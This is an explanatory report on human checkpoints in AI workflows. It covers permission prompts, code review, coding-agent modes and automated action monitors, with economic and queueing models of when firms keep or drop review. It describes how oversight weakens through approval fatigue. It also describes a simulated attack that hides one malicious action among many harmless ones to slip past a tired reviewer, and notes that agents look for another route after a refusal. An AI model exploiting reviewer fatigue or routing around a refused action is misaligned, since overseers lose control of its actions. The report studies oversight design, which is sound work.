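# Human checkpoints in AI workflows: what they cost, how firms drop them, and what keeps them in place

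## What human checkpoints are and how they weaken or disappear

A human checkpoint is a point in an AI workflow where a person has to act, or is at least expected to look, before or after the system's output takes effect. For example, a bank may require a loan officer to confirm every refusal that a model recommends, or a software team may have somebody read AI-written code before it reaches customers. Firms add checkpoints because AI systems make mistakes, some of which are expensive or impossible to undo. However, checkpoints also take staff time and cause delays.

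Laws and company policies usually use the term "human oversight", which is broader than "checkpoint". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses it for anything that lets people watch an automated system, check its results, step in or overrule it. "Human in the loop" is broader still, because it also includes people who label training data. A checkpoint has a fixed place in the workflow, so an outsider can ask whether anyone was there and what they did.

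That question has become more pressing with AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing before release leaves gaps that only supervision during the run can fill. They also argue at length that people supervise agents badly and get worse at it with practice. If both points hold, adding more checkpoints is not enough to make a system safe.

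### The main forms

The strictest form of human checkpoint is the approval gate, which stops the workflow until a person says yes or no. It delays every item, good or bad.

In a review of finished output, a person checks a whole piece of work, such as a report or a code change, after the system has completed it. The review can happen before the work takes effect, in which case it can also serve as an approval gate, or afterwards. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a setting that lets it edit files in the project folder without asking. Anthropic recommends this setting to programmers who would rather review the changes later. Reviewing afterwards is reasonable when a mistake is easy to reverse.

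Under escalation, the system handles routine cases itself and passes uncertain ones to a person. This check depends on the system sorting cases correctly, because a person never sees a case that the system gets wrong with high confidence.

In sampling review, a person examines a chosen share of outputs, often after they have taken effect. This can expose a bad process but will not stop a particular bad output. If a fraction *p* of outputs is faulty and the reviewer picks *n* at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty output is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply this formula to audits of whether staff at AI labs understand the research that AI did for them. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At 10% it takes 44 audits,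 and at 5% it takes 90. By the same formula, a failure rate of 1% would take 459, so sampling suits common faults much better than rare ones. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the auditor recognises them.

In live monitoring, a person watches a running system and can interrupt it. Outputs don't need prior approval, but the person must stay attentive, which is hard when the system mostly works well. Mitchell and colleagues connect this difficulty to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a machine handles alone, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

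### Permission prompts and pull requests

Two checkpoints from software work recur throughout the evidence, because software firms adopted AI agents early and keep good records.

A permission prompt is an agent's request for approval of a single action. For example, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent proposes a command that installs a package. The tool pauses and shows the command. The programmer can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the tool not to ask about such commands again. If the programmer approves, the command runs and the agent continues. After a refusal, the agent typically looks for another route, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands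 or reach the network.

The programmer often has little information for deciding whether to approve a command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Even an expert can't tell what some commands will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short, ordinary-looking command that runs a Python setup script. Whoever approves the command also approves any code in the script without seeing it.

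A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase. *About pull requests*, from the code-hosting service GitHub, describes the usual stages. The author makes a separate copy of the code, called a branch, saves changes to it, and opens the pull request, which shows colleagues every changed line. They comment and ask for corrections while automated tests run. When everyone is satisfied, somebody merges the change into the main codebase. This review is an approval gate only if the codebase's administrators require approvals before a merge, which GitHub lets them do. Otherwise, a hurried team can skip it.

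A permission prompt covers one action and records a yes or a no, whereas a pull request may cover a week's work and records comments, names and times. Researchers therefore know much more about how code review has changed than about how people respond to permission prompts.

### Removed, thinned, handed over or moved

People who say that a firm has "dropped human review" may mean any of four changes, and the consequences differ.

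A firm removes a checkpoint when it takes the person out and puts nothing in their place. Claude Code has a bypass mode that skips nearly all permission prompts, and other coding agents have an equivalent, often nicknamed "YOLO mode". A checkpoint can also disappear gradually, since each click on "don't ask again" removes it for one class of commands.

A checkpoint weakens when people keep approving work but review it less closely, even though the documented workflow stays the same. The end result is a nominal checkpoint, which remains in the workflow diagram but stops few or no errors. This has two causes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect even the first item a reviewer sees. Approval fatigue builds with repetition, as a person who has clicked "approve" many times stops reading closely. Participants in *Let the Agent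 Do It?* described growing less careful over time and sometimes skipping review altogether under time pressure.

Accidents have been reported both where checkpoints were removed and where they existed in name only. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without approval prompts, and in 31, the prompts gave too little information for anyone to judge the action. These counts do not show which is more dangerous, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ran without incident.

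In a handover, a model or program takes over from the person and decides whether an action may proceed. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a separate model reviews actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the user's request. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. Unlike a removal, a handover leaves a check in place that can still block an action. However, the user may have little control over how that check decides, which *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticizes in commercial agents generally.

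Finally, a firm can move a checkpoint so that a person reviews the plan, the final output or a sample instead of every step. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the code and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the code until the programmer accepts the plan. One option for accepting the plan also switches the session into auto mode, so the programmer can approve the plan and hand over the remaining approvals with a single keystroke.

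It is not always obvious whether a checkpoint has moved or disappeared. A team that turns off permission prompts may say that it relies on pull requests instead. Reviewing pull requests can catch bad code, but it can't catch a command that deletes a customer database, because the deletion never appears in a pull request.

Handing over or moving a checkpoint doesn't necessarily make a workflow less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) opens with an example that shows why. Two guards monitor the same coding agent. One asks a person to approve a handful of actions, while the other asks about hundreds, nearly all harmless, and by the three-hundredth the person is approving out of habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one command in 300 would delete a database and the tired reviewer would stop it 20% of the time. If an automated check flags the deletion 90% of the time and a fresh reviewer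 then refuses it 80% of the time, the catch rate is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the person answers five prompts instead of 300. But if the check flags the deletion only 10% of the time, the catch rate is 8%, and the firm would be better off with the tired reviewer.

Moving a checkpoint to the plan saves attention in the same way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission prompts. People evidently engage more with plans, although a programmer may reject one because of taste rather than danger. A plan also protects the user only as far as the agent follows it, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted the plan to show what the agent would do.

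Whether an automated check improves oversight depends largely on what it replaces. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its check as a substantial improvement for people who had switched permission prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads each command carefully. It advises against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

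### Measures that tell the changes apart

Five measures come up repeatedly in the evidence.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Share of outputs that at least one person reviews | Whether the reviewer read anything |
| Time per review | Time spent on an item or, more often, time from first review to decision | Waiting time inflates it; experts are quick for good reasons |
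| Approval rate | Share of reviewed items that the reviewer accepts | How many items deserved acceptance |
| Share of silent approvals | Share of approvals without a written comment | Careful readings that turned up nothing; remarks made in conversation |
| Catch rate | Share of faulty or dangerous items that the reviewer stops | Sound items that the reviewer wrongly refuses |

Coverage is the easiest measure to collect, and it shows three of the changes. When a firm removes a checkpoint, coverage falls and doesn't rise anywhere else. When a firm hands a checkpoint over to automated checks, human coverage falls and automated coverage rises. When a firm moves a checkpoint, coverage falls at one point in the workflow and rises at another, so anyone who counts only at the old point will mistake the move for a removal. Thinning is harder to detect because coverage may not change at all.

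Firms often go through several of these changes together. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a software company that shifted review from people to automated tools. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The remaining human review also thinned, as the share of pull requests with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, but rose from roughly 56% to roughly 70% of those a person reviewed.

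Bodkin and colleagues found that review in public AI projects may have thinned without losing coverage. For pull requests without detectable AI use, coverage held near 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026, while reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of their earlier level. But regular contributors were submitting far more code by the end, so comments per line could have fallen even if each reviewer wrote as many as before. Bodkin and colleagues warn that steady figures do not prove good understanding, nor do changed figures prove poor understanding.

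Review time is also hard to interpret. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge, with no more rounds of revision, which the researchers attribute to a bottleneck in review. Elapsed time can therefore rise while reviewers' attention falls. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review time that drops while the approval rate stays constant, or that doesn't increase as the work gets more complex.

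The approval rate is the figure people quote most, but on its own it is a poor measure of how carefully people review commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful reviewer who gets 1,000 prompts, 30 of them for dangerous commands, and refuses exactly those 30 has a 97% approval rate. So does a careless reviewer who gets 200 dangerous commands in 1,000 prompts, refuses only 30 of them and approves everything else. If *d* is the share of commands that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of safe commands that the reviewer refuses, the approval rate is 1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*, so many combinations of the three produce the same rate. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex. They likely do, but the approval rate doesn't establish it, and Anthropic itself grants that most of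 the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Catch rate, the share of bad items that reviewers stop, distinguishes the two offices, at 100% against 15%. Measuring it requires knowing which items were bad, and the usual method is to hide known faults, called seeded errors, among real items. Anthropic ran a similar test in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and its automated check stopped 89%. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend seeded errors, but they warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that any measure of reviewers can become a target. Catch rate also needs to be read alongside the share of sound items refused, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every fault.

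## Economic models of when a firm keeps or drops a checkpoint

A checkpoint pays for itself when the harm it prevents is worth more than the review costs. For a single case, the condition is:

*p* × *q* × *H* > *w* × *t* + *d* × *D*

On the left, *p* is the AI's error rate, *q* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *H* is the harm the firm avoids with each catch. On the right, *w* is the reviewer's hourly wage, *t* is the hours a review takes, *D* is the hours the case is held up, and *d* is the cost of each hour of delay.

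If a firm pays its reviewers $40 an hour, a six-minute review costs $4. If the review also delays the case by half an hour, and delay costs $2 an hour, the total is $5 a case. If an uncaught error costs $2,000 and reviewers catch 60% of errors, the checkpoint breaks even at an error rate of 5 / (0.6 × 2,000), or about 0.42%. The firm saves money by dropping the checkpoint only if the error rate is lower than that.

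The break-even error rate is higher when reviewers catch fewer errors. Paid testers in Anthropic's test stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that catch rate the break-even error rate rises to about 1.84%. A firm whose AI gets 1% of cases wrong should therefore keep a checkpoint if its reviewers are good, and improve or drop it if they are poor.

The rule leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting good work. If reviewers reject 2% of good cases and each rejection costs $50 in rework, review costs about $6 a case and the break-even rate rises to 0.5%. The rule also implies that a firm will sometimes skip a review that would have improved the decision. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper on prediction and judgment, similarly concludes that people hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions.

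### What changes as AI use matures

As a firm's use of AI matures, errors tend to become rarer and volume grows. Suppose the firm in the example starts with 1,000 cases a month and an AI that gets 2% of them wrong. Review saves an average of $24 a case, far more than it costs. Later the error rate falls to 0.3% and volume rises to 20,000 cases a month. Review now saves only $3.60 a case, less than it costs, so the firm drops it.

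Total harm nevertheless goes up. In the early period, eight errors a month got past the reviewers and cost $16,000. Without review, 60 errors a month get through and cost $120,000. By the firm's own figures, dropping review is still the right decision, because reviewing everything would cost $100,000 a month and prevent only $72,000 of harm.

The checkpoint would survive if reviews cost less as errors became rarer, but there are good reasons to doubt that review costs will fall this way. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that when an AI system does the analysis itself, reviewers can find an error only if they already know the right analysis or work it out independently. The promised savings then depend on relaxing oversight.

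That argument is too strong for some kinds of work. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that in software engineering, programs can verify much of the output and errors surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment. Even in software, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents can produce more code changes. It describes a reviewer who skims a change as making a cost-benefit decision.

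A firm also has to know its AI's error rate to apply the rule, and its review records can understate that rate. The records include only the errors that reviewers caught, which is *p* × *q*. If the AI gets 2% of cases wrong and reviewers catch 13.6% of those errors, the records show errors in 0.27% of cases. A manager who treats 0.27% as the true error rate and assumes that reviewers catch 60% of errors will drop the checkpoint. Yet even at a 13.6% catch rate the checkpoint just covers its cost, and the expected harm before review is $40 per case.

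Careful sampling avoids this mistake but takes a lot of work. By the sampling formula in the previous section, a firm that wants 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.42% needs about 720 randomly chosen cases with no errors. An AI with a true error rate of 0.3% would pass that test only about 12% of the time, so the firm would usually need a much larger sample.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies how many expert evaluations a firm needs before it can safely release some outputs without review. The number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the margin between the AI's true error rate and the highest rate the firm will tolerate. In the paper's simulations, 600 evaluations were enough for a margin of five percentage points, but 16,300 were needed for a margin of one point.

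They also tested their method on questions about financial reports, allowing errors in at most 5% of released answers. With 1,000 evaluations, the method usually had too little evidence to release anything. With 5,000, it released about 24% of answers, of which 1.2% were wrong. Some simpler rules, which relied on repeated high scores from a second AI model, released 77% to 87% of answers but exceeded the 5% limit every time. A firm can gather this kind of evidence most cheaply while its checkpoint is still running, provided the reviewers are careful enough for their verdicts to be reliable.

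### Why delay climbs near capacity

Decisions also take longer as volume grows. In the simplest queueing model, an average of λ cases an hour arrive at random, and one reviewer can handle an average of μ an hour, with review times that also vary at random. The average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (μ − λ) hours.

If a reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour and eight arrive each hour, a case therefore takes half an hour on average, including the wait. The average rises to two hours at 9.5 arrivals an hour and to ten hours at 9.9. In the worked example, those delays raise the cost of review from $5 a case to $8 and then $24. The break-even error rate rises from 0.42% to 0.67% and then 2%, although neither the AI nor the reviewer has changed.

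The average also understates the delay that an extra case causes, because each one holds up the cases behind it. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, one more case adds about 40 hours of waiting across the whole queue. If the firm reviews a random half of the 9.5 cases instead, the average time for a reviewed case drops from two hours to about 11 minutes. A second reviewer would also shorten the queue. A firm that considers only full review or none may therefore drop a checkpoint that it could have kept for some of its cases.

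The queue model assumes that reviewers work at a constant speed, but reviewers with a backlog often hurry. When they do, delays grow less than the model predicts and the catch rate falls.

### Reviewers who tire or stop checking

The catch rate has been fixed so far, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. Each review beyond that lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate reaches 20% at the 65th review. The model does not include breaks or recovery.

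The author tested this in a simulation, using 125 coding-agent actions that he labeled by hand and deliberately weighted toward hard cases. Fixed rules and a language model gave the actions risk scores from 0 to 100. The simulation varied the score above which the system asked the reviewer to approve an action, and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the system never asked or because the tired reviewer missed them.

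| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when the system asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, asking about everything was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of actions. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the simulated attack succeeded 40% of the time against a system that sent 88% of routine actions for review, and never against one that sent 26%.

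The study involved no human reviewers, and the paper acknowledges that its result follows from the fatigue curve it assumes. It does show that a plausible amount of fatigue is enough to make full review the worse choice. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from one small set of actions and a scoring system that sorted those actions badly.

A reviewer who is neither tired nor biased may also decide that checking isn't worth the effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and a worker who finds an error redoes the task. The worker weighs the effort of checking against its expected benefit, which is proportional to the AI's error rate. In the paper's illustrative example, the AI fails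 35% of the time. If that fell to 5%, a worker would need to be seven times as good at spotting errors before any checking was worthwhile.

The firm usually has more at stake than the worker. In the same example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the firm, so the worker stops checking when the firm would still want checks. A slightly better AI may also lead a worker to switch abruptly from doing the whole task by hand to delegating it without any check. A better AI can therefore make the results worse for workers who are poor at checking. Huang and colleagues find that workers check under a wider range of conditions when the firm can observe checking and pays them for it.

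They also fit the model to data on one clinician who diagnosed 38 patient cases with and without AI help. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time and got 15 cases entirely right, compared with 17 without it. A difference of two cases is far too small to test the theory, but a worker in the model might accept this loss of accuracy to save time when an employer might not.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models whether a person or an AI should have the final say. The AI finds the best option with probability *E*, and the person chooses how much effort to put into looking for it. If the AI has the final say, the person's work matters only when the AI fails, so the person puts in less effort as *E* rises. Athey and colleagues compare this to falling asleep at the wheel. Giving the person the final say can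 keep effort higher, because a person who dislikes the AI's choices has a reason to look for something better.

The simplest version of the model assumes that the person wants what the firm wants and, without AI, always finds the best option. Once an AI with probability *E* of success has the final say, the person finds the best option with probability 1 − *E*, and the firm gets *E* + (1 − *E*)² of the full value. An AI that succeeds half the time therefore leaves the firm with 75%, which is worse than having no AI, and only a perfect AI restores the full value. Real people aren't perfect without AI, so the size of the loss means little, but a firm can lose money by adding a mediocre AI to a job that an attentive person was doing well.

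A reviewer's effort doesn't help much if the reviewer has no independent information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent evidence when they and the AI draw on the same facts. For example, a loan officer who reads the same application as the model may take their agreement as confirmation, although it adds little. Working with the AI can improve the decision or make it worse, depending on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's and how capable the AI is.

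### Sending only some cases to people

If attention is scarce, the firm needs to know which cases people should review. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compares, at each level of AI confidence, the AI's own accuracy with the accuracy of people who see its estimate. The firm should automate the cases where the AI is more accurate alone and send the rest to people.

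An online experiment tested this by asking participants to judge whether statements were true. When the AI was confident, participants trusted their own information too much and would have done better to follow the AI. The best policy sent people only the statements that the AI rated between about 33% and 69% likely to be true. It got 74.9% of statements right, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people who decided every case with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's estimate made no significant difference on the cases they handled.

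Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz came to a similar view in an earlier study of radiologists. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), they recommend giving most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help, unless radiologists can learn to use the AI's predictions better.

In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o, the model in their experiment. The share of cases that should go to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Requiring people to decide every case with the newer model's help would lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%, so an approval gate on every case would do harm even if the reviewers worked for free.

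These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities just as they did to the old one's. The participants were amateurs, and the calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, although the value of review depends heavily on what a mistake costs. In the cases that people handle, human judgment raises accuracy by about 5 percentage points with GPT-4o and 2.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a wrong answer costs $100 and a review costs $5, human review roughly breaks even with the old model and loses about $2 a case with the new one. If a wrong answer costs $2,000, review with the new model saves about $58 a case before subtracting the $5 review cost.

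Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the READY evaluation, in which two systems 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy needed 39.2% and 29.6% human review to reach the same reliability target. Presumably the system that needed less review was better at identifying the cases it was likely to get wrong.

### When others bear the harm

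The break-even rule includes only the harm the firm itself would bear, but customers and the public often bear part of the cost of an error. If the firm bears only 40% of the $2,000, each caught error saves it $800, and its break-even error rate at a 60% catch rate rises from 0.42% to about 1.04%. Between those two rates, the firm drops a checkpoint even though it prevents more harm than it costs. At an error rate of 0.7%, for example, a $5 review prevents an average of $8.40 of harm, but the firm would have borne only $3.36 of it. Liability rules can narrow the gap by raising the firm's share.

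*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy by comparing the cost of automating each task with the cost of verifying the result. A firm automates a task when a machine is cheaper than a worker. It can afford to verify the result when checking costs less than its "verification budget", the most it will pay for safety on that task. Tasks that are cheap to automate fall in the "safe industrial zone" if the firm can afford to verify them and in the "runaway risk zone" if it can't. People keep doing the remaining tasks because automating them costs too much, whether or not anyone can verify the results.

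In this model, the cost of verifying equals the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to discover an error, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, whereas a bad venture capital investment may take years to recognize. More computing power makes automation cheaper but doesn't shorten that wait, so more tasks move into the runaway risk zone. Firms still deploy AI for these tasks because their own expected losses are smaller than the cost of checking, and others bear the rest of the risk.

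Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to verify AI. Two similar systems are likely to share blind spots, so a firm that chooses this seemingly cheap check may believe it has verified work that still contains the original errors. Catalini and colleagues assume the penalty for this is large but don't measure it. Their paper is theoretical and has no data on firms that kept or dropped checkpoints. Its division of tasks into those a firm can afford to verify and those it can't is also too simple, since firms can often pay for a partial check.

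### Harms and skills that are hard to price

The obvious objection to all these models is that nobody knows the value of *H*. Rare disasters can make up most of *H* without ever appearing in a firm's records. Suppose an ordinary error costs $500, but one in 10,000 costs $15 million. The average is about $2,000, as in the worked example. A firm that has seen 1,000 errors has about a 90% chance of never having seen a $15 million error, so it will probably estimate the harm at $500 and put its break-even error rate at 1.67% instead of 0.42%.

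Knowing the true odds would only partly solve the problem. A firm worth $3 million cannot lose $15 million, so its expected loss is about $800 per error, or 40% of the total. The rule also assumes that reviewers catch rare, severe errors as often as ordinary ones. A large possible harm is a reason to keep a checkpoint only if the reviewer has a reasonable chance of stopping it. If reviewers miss all the severe errors, review prevents only the $500 errors, and the higher break-even rate is the right one.

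Lost skill is another cost that doesn't appear in the price of a single review. Catalini and colleagues include it in their model, where experience builds up through hands-on work and deliberate practice and fades over time. If practice halves, experience eventually halves too, and at a given wage the cost of each verification doubles. An individual firm has little reason to count this cost, because the junior staff it trains may leave for a competitor.

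However, keeping a checkpoint may not preserve reviewers' skill. In Catalini and colleagues' equation, time spent reviewing adds nothing to experience. That may be too pessimistic, but Mitchell and colleagues likewise argue that people get worse at supervising agents with practice. If so, a firm that wants competent reviewers in ten years must also pay people to do some of the work themselves or to practice on simulated cases.

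A firm that cannot put a price on these harms can still use the rule to work out how large the average harm would have to be for review to pay for itself. With an error rate of 0.1%, a $5 review and a 60% catch rate, the answer is about $8,300 per error. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it is about $36,800. A manager can usually say whether an average error could plausibly cost that much. That is unlikely for typos in product descriptions but quite possible for commands that can delete a customer database.

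## Measured costs of human review in time, delay and staff

If a code change waits two days for a reviewer who then reads it in 12 minutes, the firm pays for 12 minutes of work and bears two days of delay. Studies of "review time" may measure the reading, the waiting or both, and the choice affects the estimated cost.

Active review time determines how many staff a checkpoint needs. If each change takes 12 minutes to review, 100 changes a day take 20 hours, which requires a little over three people if each can review carefully for six hours a day. Waiting time depends mostly on how busy the reviewers are and, as the queue model showed, it can rise steeply even when the review time per case stays the same. Software firms have plenty of data on elapsed time but very little on active review time. Hospitals have better data on active time because electronic health records log what clinicians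 do on screen.

### Time in review at software firms

The most widely quoted figures come from Faros, which sells software that combines a company's engineering records and helps the company manage its use of AI. Faros' 2025 report covered more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. According to the summary on Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* page, developers on teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%.

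Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams and gives larger increases. Median time in review rose by 441.5% between low and high AI adoption, and average time in review by 199.6%. The median wait before review started rose by 156.6%. Pull requests merged without any review, by a person or an AI agent, rose by 31.3%.

A 441.5% rise means the typical review took about 5.4 times as long. Faros doesn't give the starting time in hours, so a firm can't calculate the cost of the rise. Most teams would hardly notice an increase from 20 minutes to 108, but going from one day to more than five would disrupt almost any team.

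Faros's timings measure elapsed time, not reviewers' working hours. They come from systems such as Jira, in which teams move tasks between stages like "in progress" and "in review". A task that sits in review over a weekend adds two days to the total even if nobody opens it. Senior engineers may well be spending their most valuable hours untangling plausible-looking AI code, as Faros infers, but elapsed time can't establish that.

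Both reports used much the same method. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use and the two with the highest. It reported a measure only if at least six companies supplied data and the measure had a statistically significant correlation with AI use. Comparing each team with itself is sensible, since teams differ greatly in how they define "in review". But AI use mostly grew over the period, so the high-use quarters are usually the later ones, and a hiring freeze or a harder project in those quarters would look like an effect of AI. The significance rule also leaves out measures that showed no clear relationship with AI use, so the results may look more uniform than they were.

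Faros warns that its two reports are separate snapshots of different companies and shouldn't be read as a precise trend. But a table in its marketing piece *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* puts the 91% and the 441% side by side and labels the row a deepening bottleneck. Faros also has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, because it sells tools for governing AI-driven engineering. In the 2026 report, it advises firms to improve AI-written code before it reaches reviewers and to enforce review rules with software.

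The 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges needs a baseline too. It could mean that the unreviewed share of pull requests rose from 2% to 2.6%, or from 20% to 26%. It is not entirely clear that the figure is a share. Faros describes it as a higher rate, but if it were a count per developer, the 16.2% growth in merges per developer would account for about half of it, and the unreviewed share would have risen by only 13%.

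Faros' *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* attributes the increase in unreviewed merges to overloaded reviewers and doubts that firms chose to bypass oversight, but it offers no direct evidence on motive. Treude and Baltes (2026) note in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* that some developers now review changes inside a conversation with a coding agent, which leaves no comment on the pull request. The measured share of unreviewed merges could therefore keep rising even if somebody reviewed every change.

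### How academic timing studies compare

Academic studies have found smaller changes, partly because they measure different things. He and colleagues found that reviews took 20% longer for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones at a single company, whereas Faros compared different periods. If AI-written code fills the review queue, human-written changes wait longer too, so comparing the two misses most of the delay. The 20% and 441.5% figures could therefore both be right, although the companies differ too much for anyone to be sure.

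By contrast, *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), a year-long study of 300 engineers at one company, reported a 31.8% fall in the time pull requests spent in review. The company had introduced an in-house tool that both wrote code and reviewed it automatically. Growing AI use evidently doesn't have to lengthen review, at least when AI is also used for reviewing.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said that the effort of reviewing an AI-written pull request depended on whether it had a limited scope, a clear rationale, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it. Without these, the reviewer has to do work that the author skipped. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A round can take one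 minute or an hour, so this is weak evidence about staff time.

Randomized trials are better at isolating cause, but most have timed whole programming tasks. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, contrasts two of these trials. In a trial at Google, developers with AI worked 21% faster. In a trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI, although they had expected to be 24% faster. Either result is consistent with a large or a small amount of checking.

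METR went further than most by labeling recordings of developers' screens to measure active time. Developers who were allowed to use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task. However, this figure covers programmers checking code they had just requested, on projects they knew well, with tools from early 2025. A colleague seeing the change for the first time in a pull request could easily need longer.

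Repeating the trial has become difficult because the keenest users will no longer work without AI, even for a study. METR later found signs that AI tools had become more useful, but so many developers opted out, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly, that the group considered its new figures a likely lower bound. A trial that timed human review by randomly assigning some programmers to approve every action and others to approve none would face a similar problem.

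### More code and slightly more releases

If review is a bottleneck, AI tools should increase the amount of code firms write much more than the amount of software they finish. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, which reduced the chance that the comparison group included secret AI users. Adopting every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

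The gap between 180% more commits and 30% more releases slightly overstates the loss, because the two figures cover different tools. The 180% includes autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves, and Demirer and colleagues did not estimate a release effect for them. The gap is still large for autocomplete and interactive agents alone, at about 140% more commits against 30% more releases.

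The study can't show whether human reviewers are responsible for the rest, because it counted what developers produced at each stage and did not time reviews. Its pull-request figure covers all the pull requests that developers opened, whether or not anyone merged them.

Much of the loss also occurs before a colleague has anything to review. With interactive agents, lines of code rose by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Some of the gap between lines of code and pull requests may be developers checking and discarding an agent's work, which is a form of review, and some is probably wordier code. After a pull request, the team still has to test and integrate the change and decide when to release it, and one release may bundle any number of changes. A team that releases monthly won't release more often just because its members write code faster.

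Demirer and colleagues fit a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. If a 1% rise in a stage's input raises its output by θ%, unlimited input can multiply output by at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). With their best-fitting values, σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, an infinite supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most about 59% if people there worked the same hours as before.

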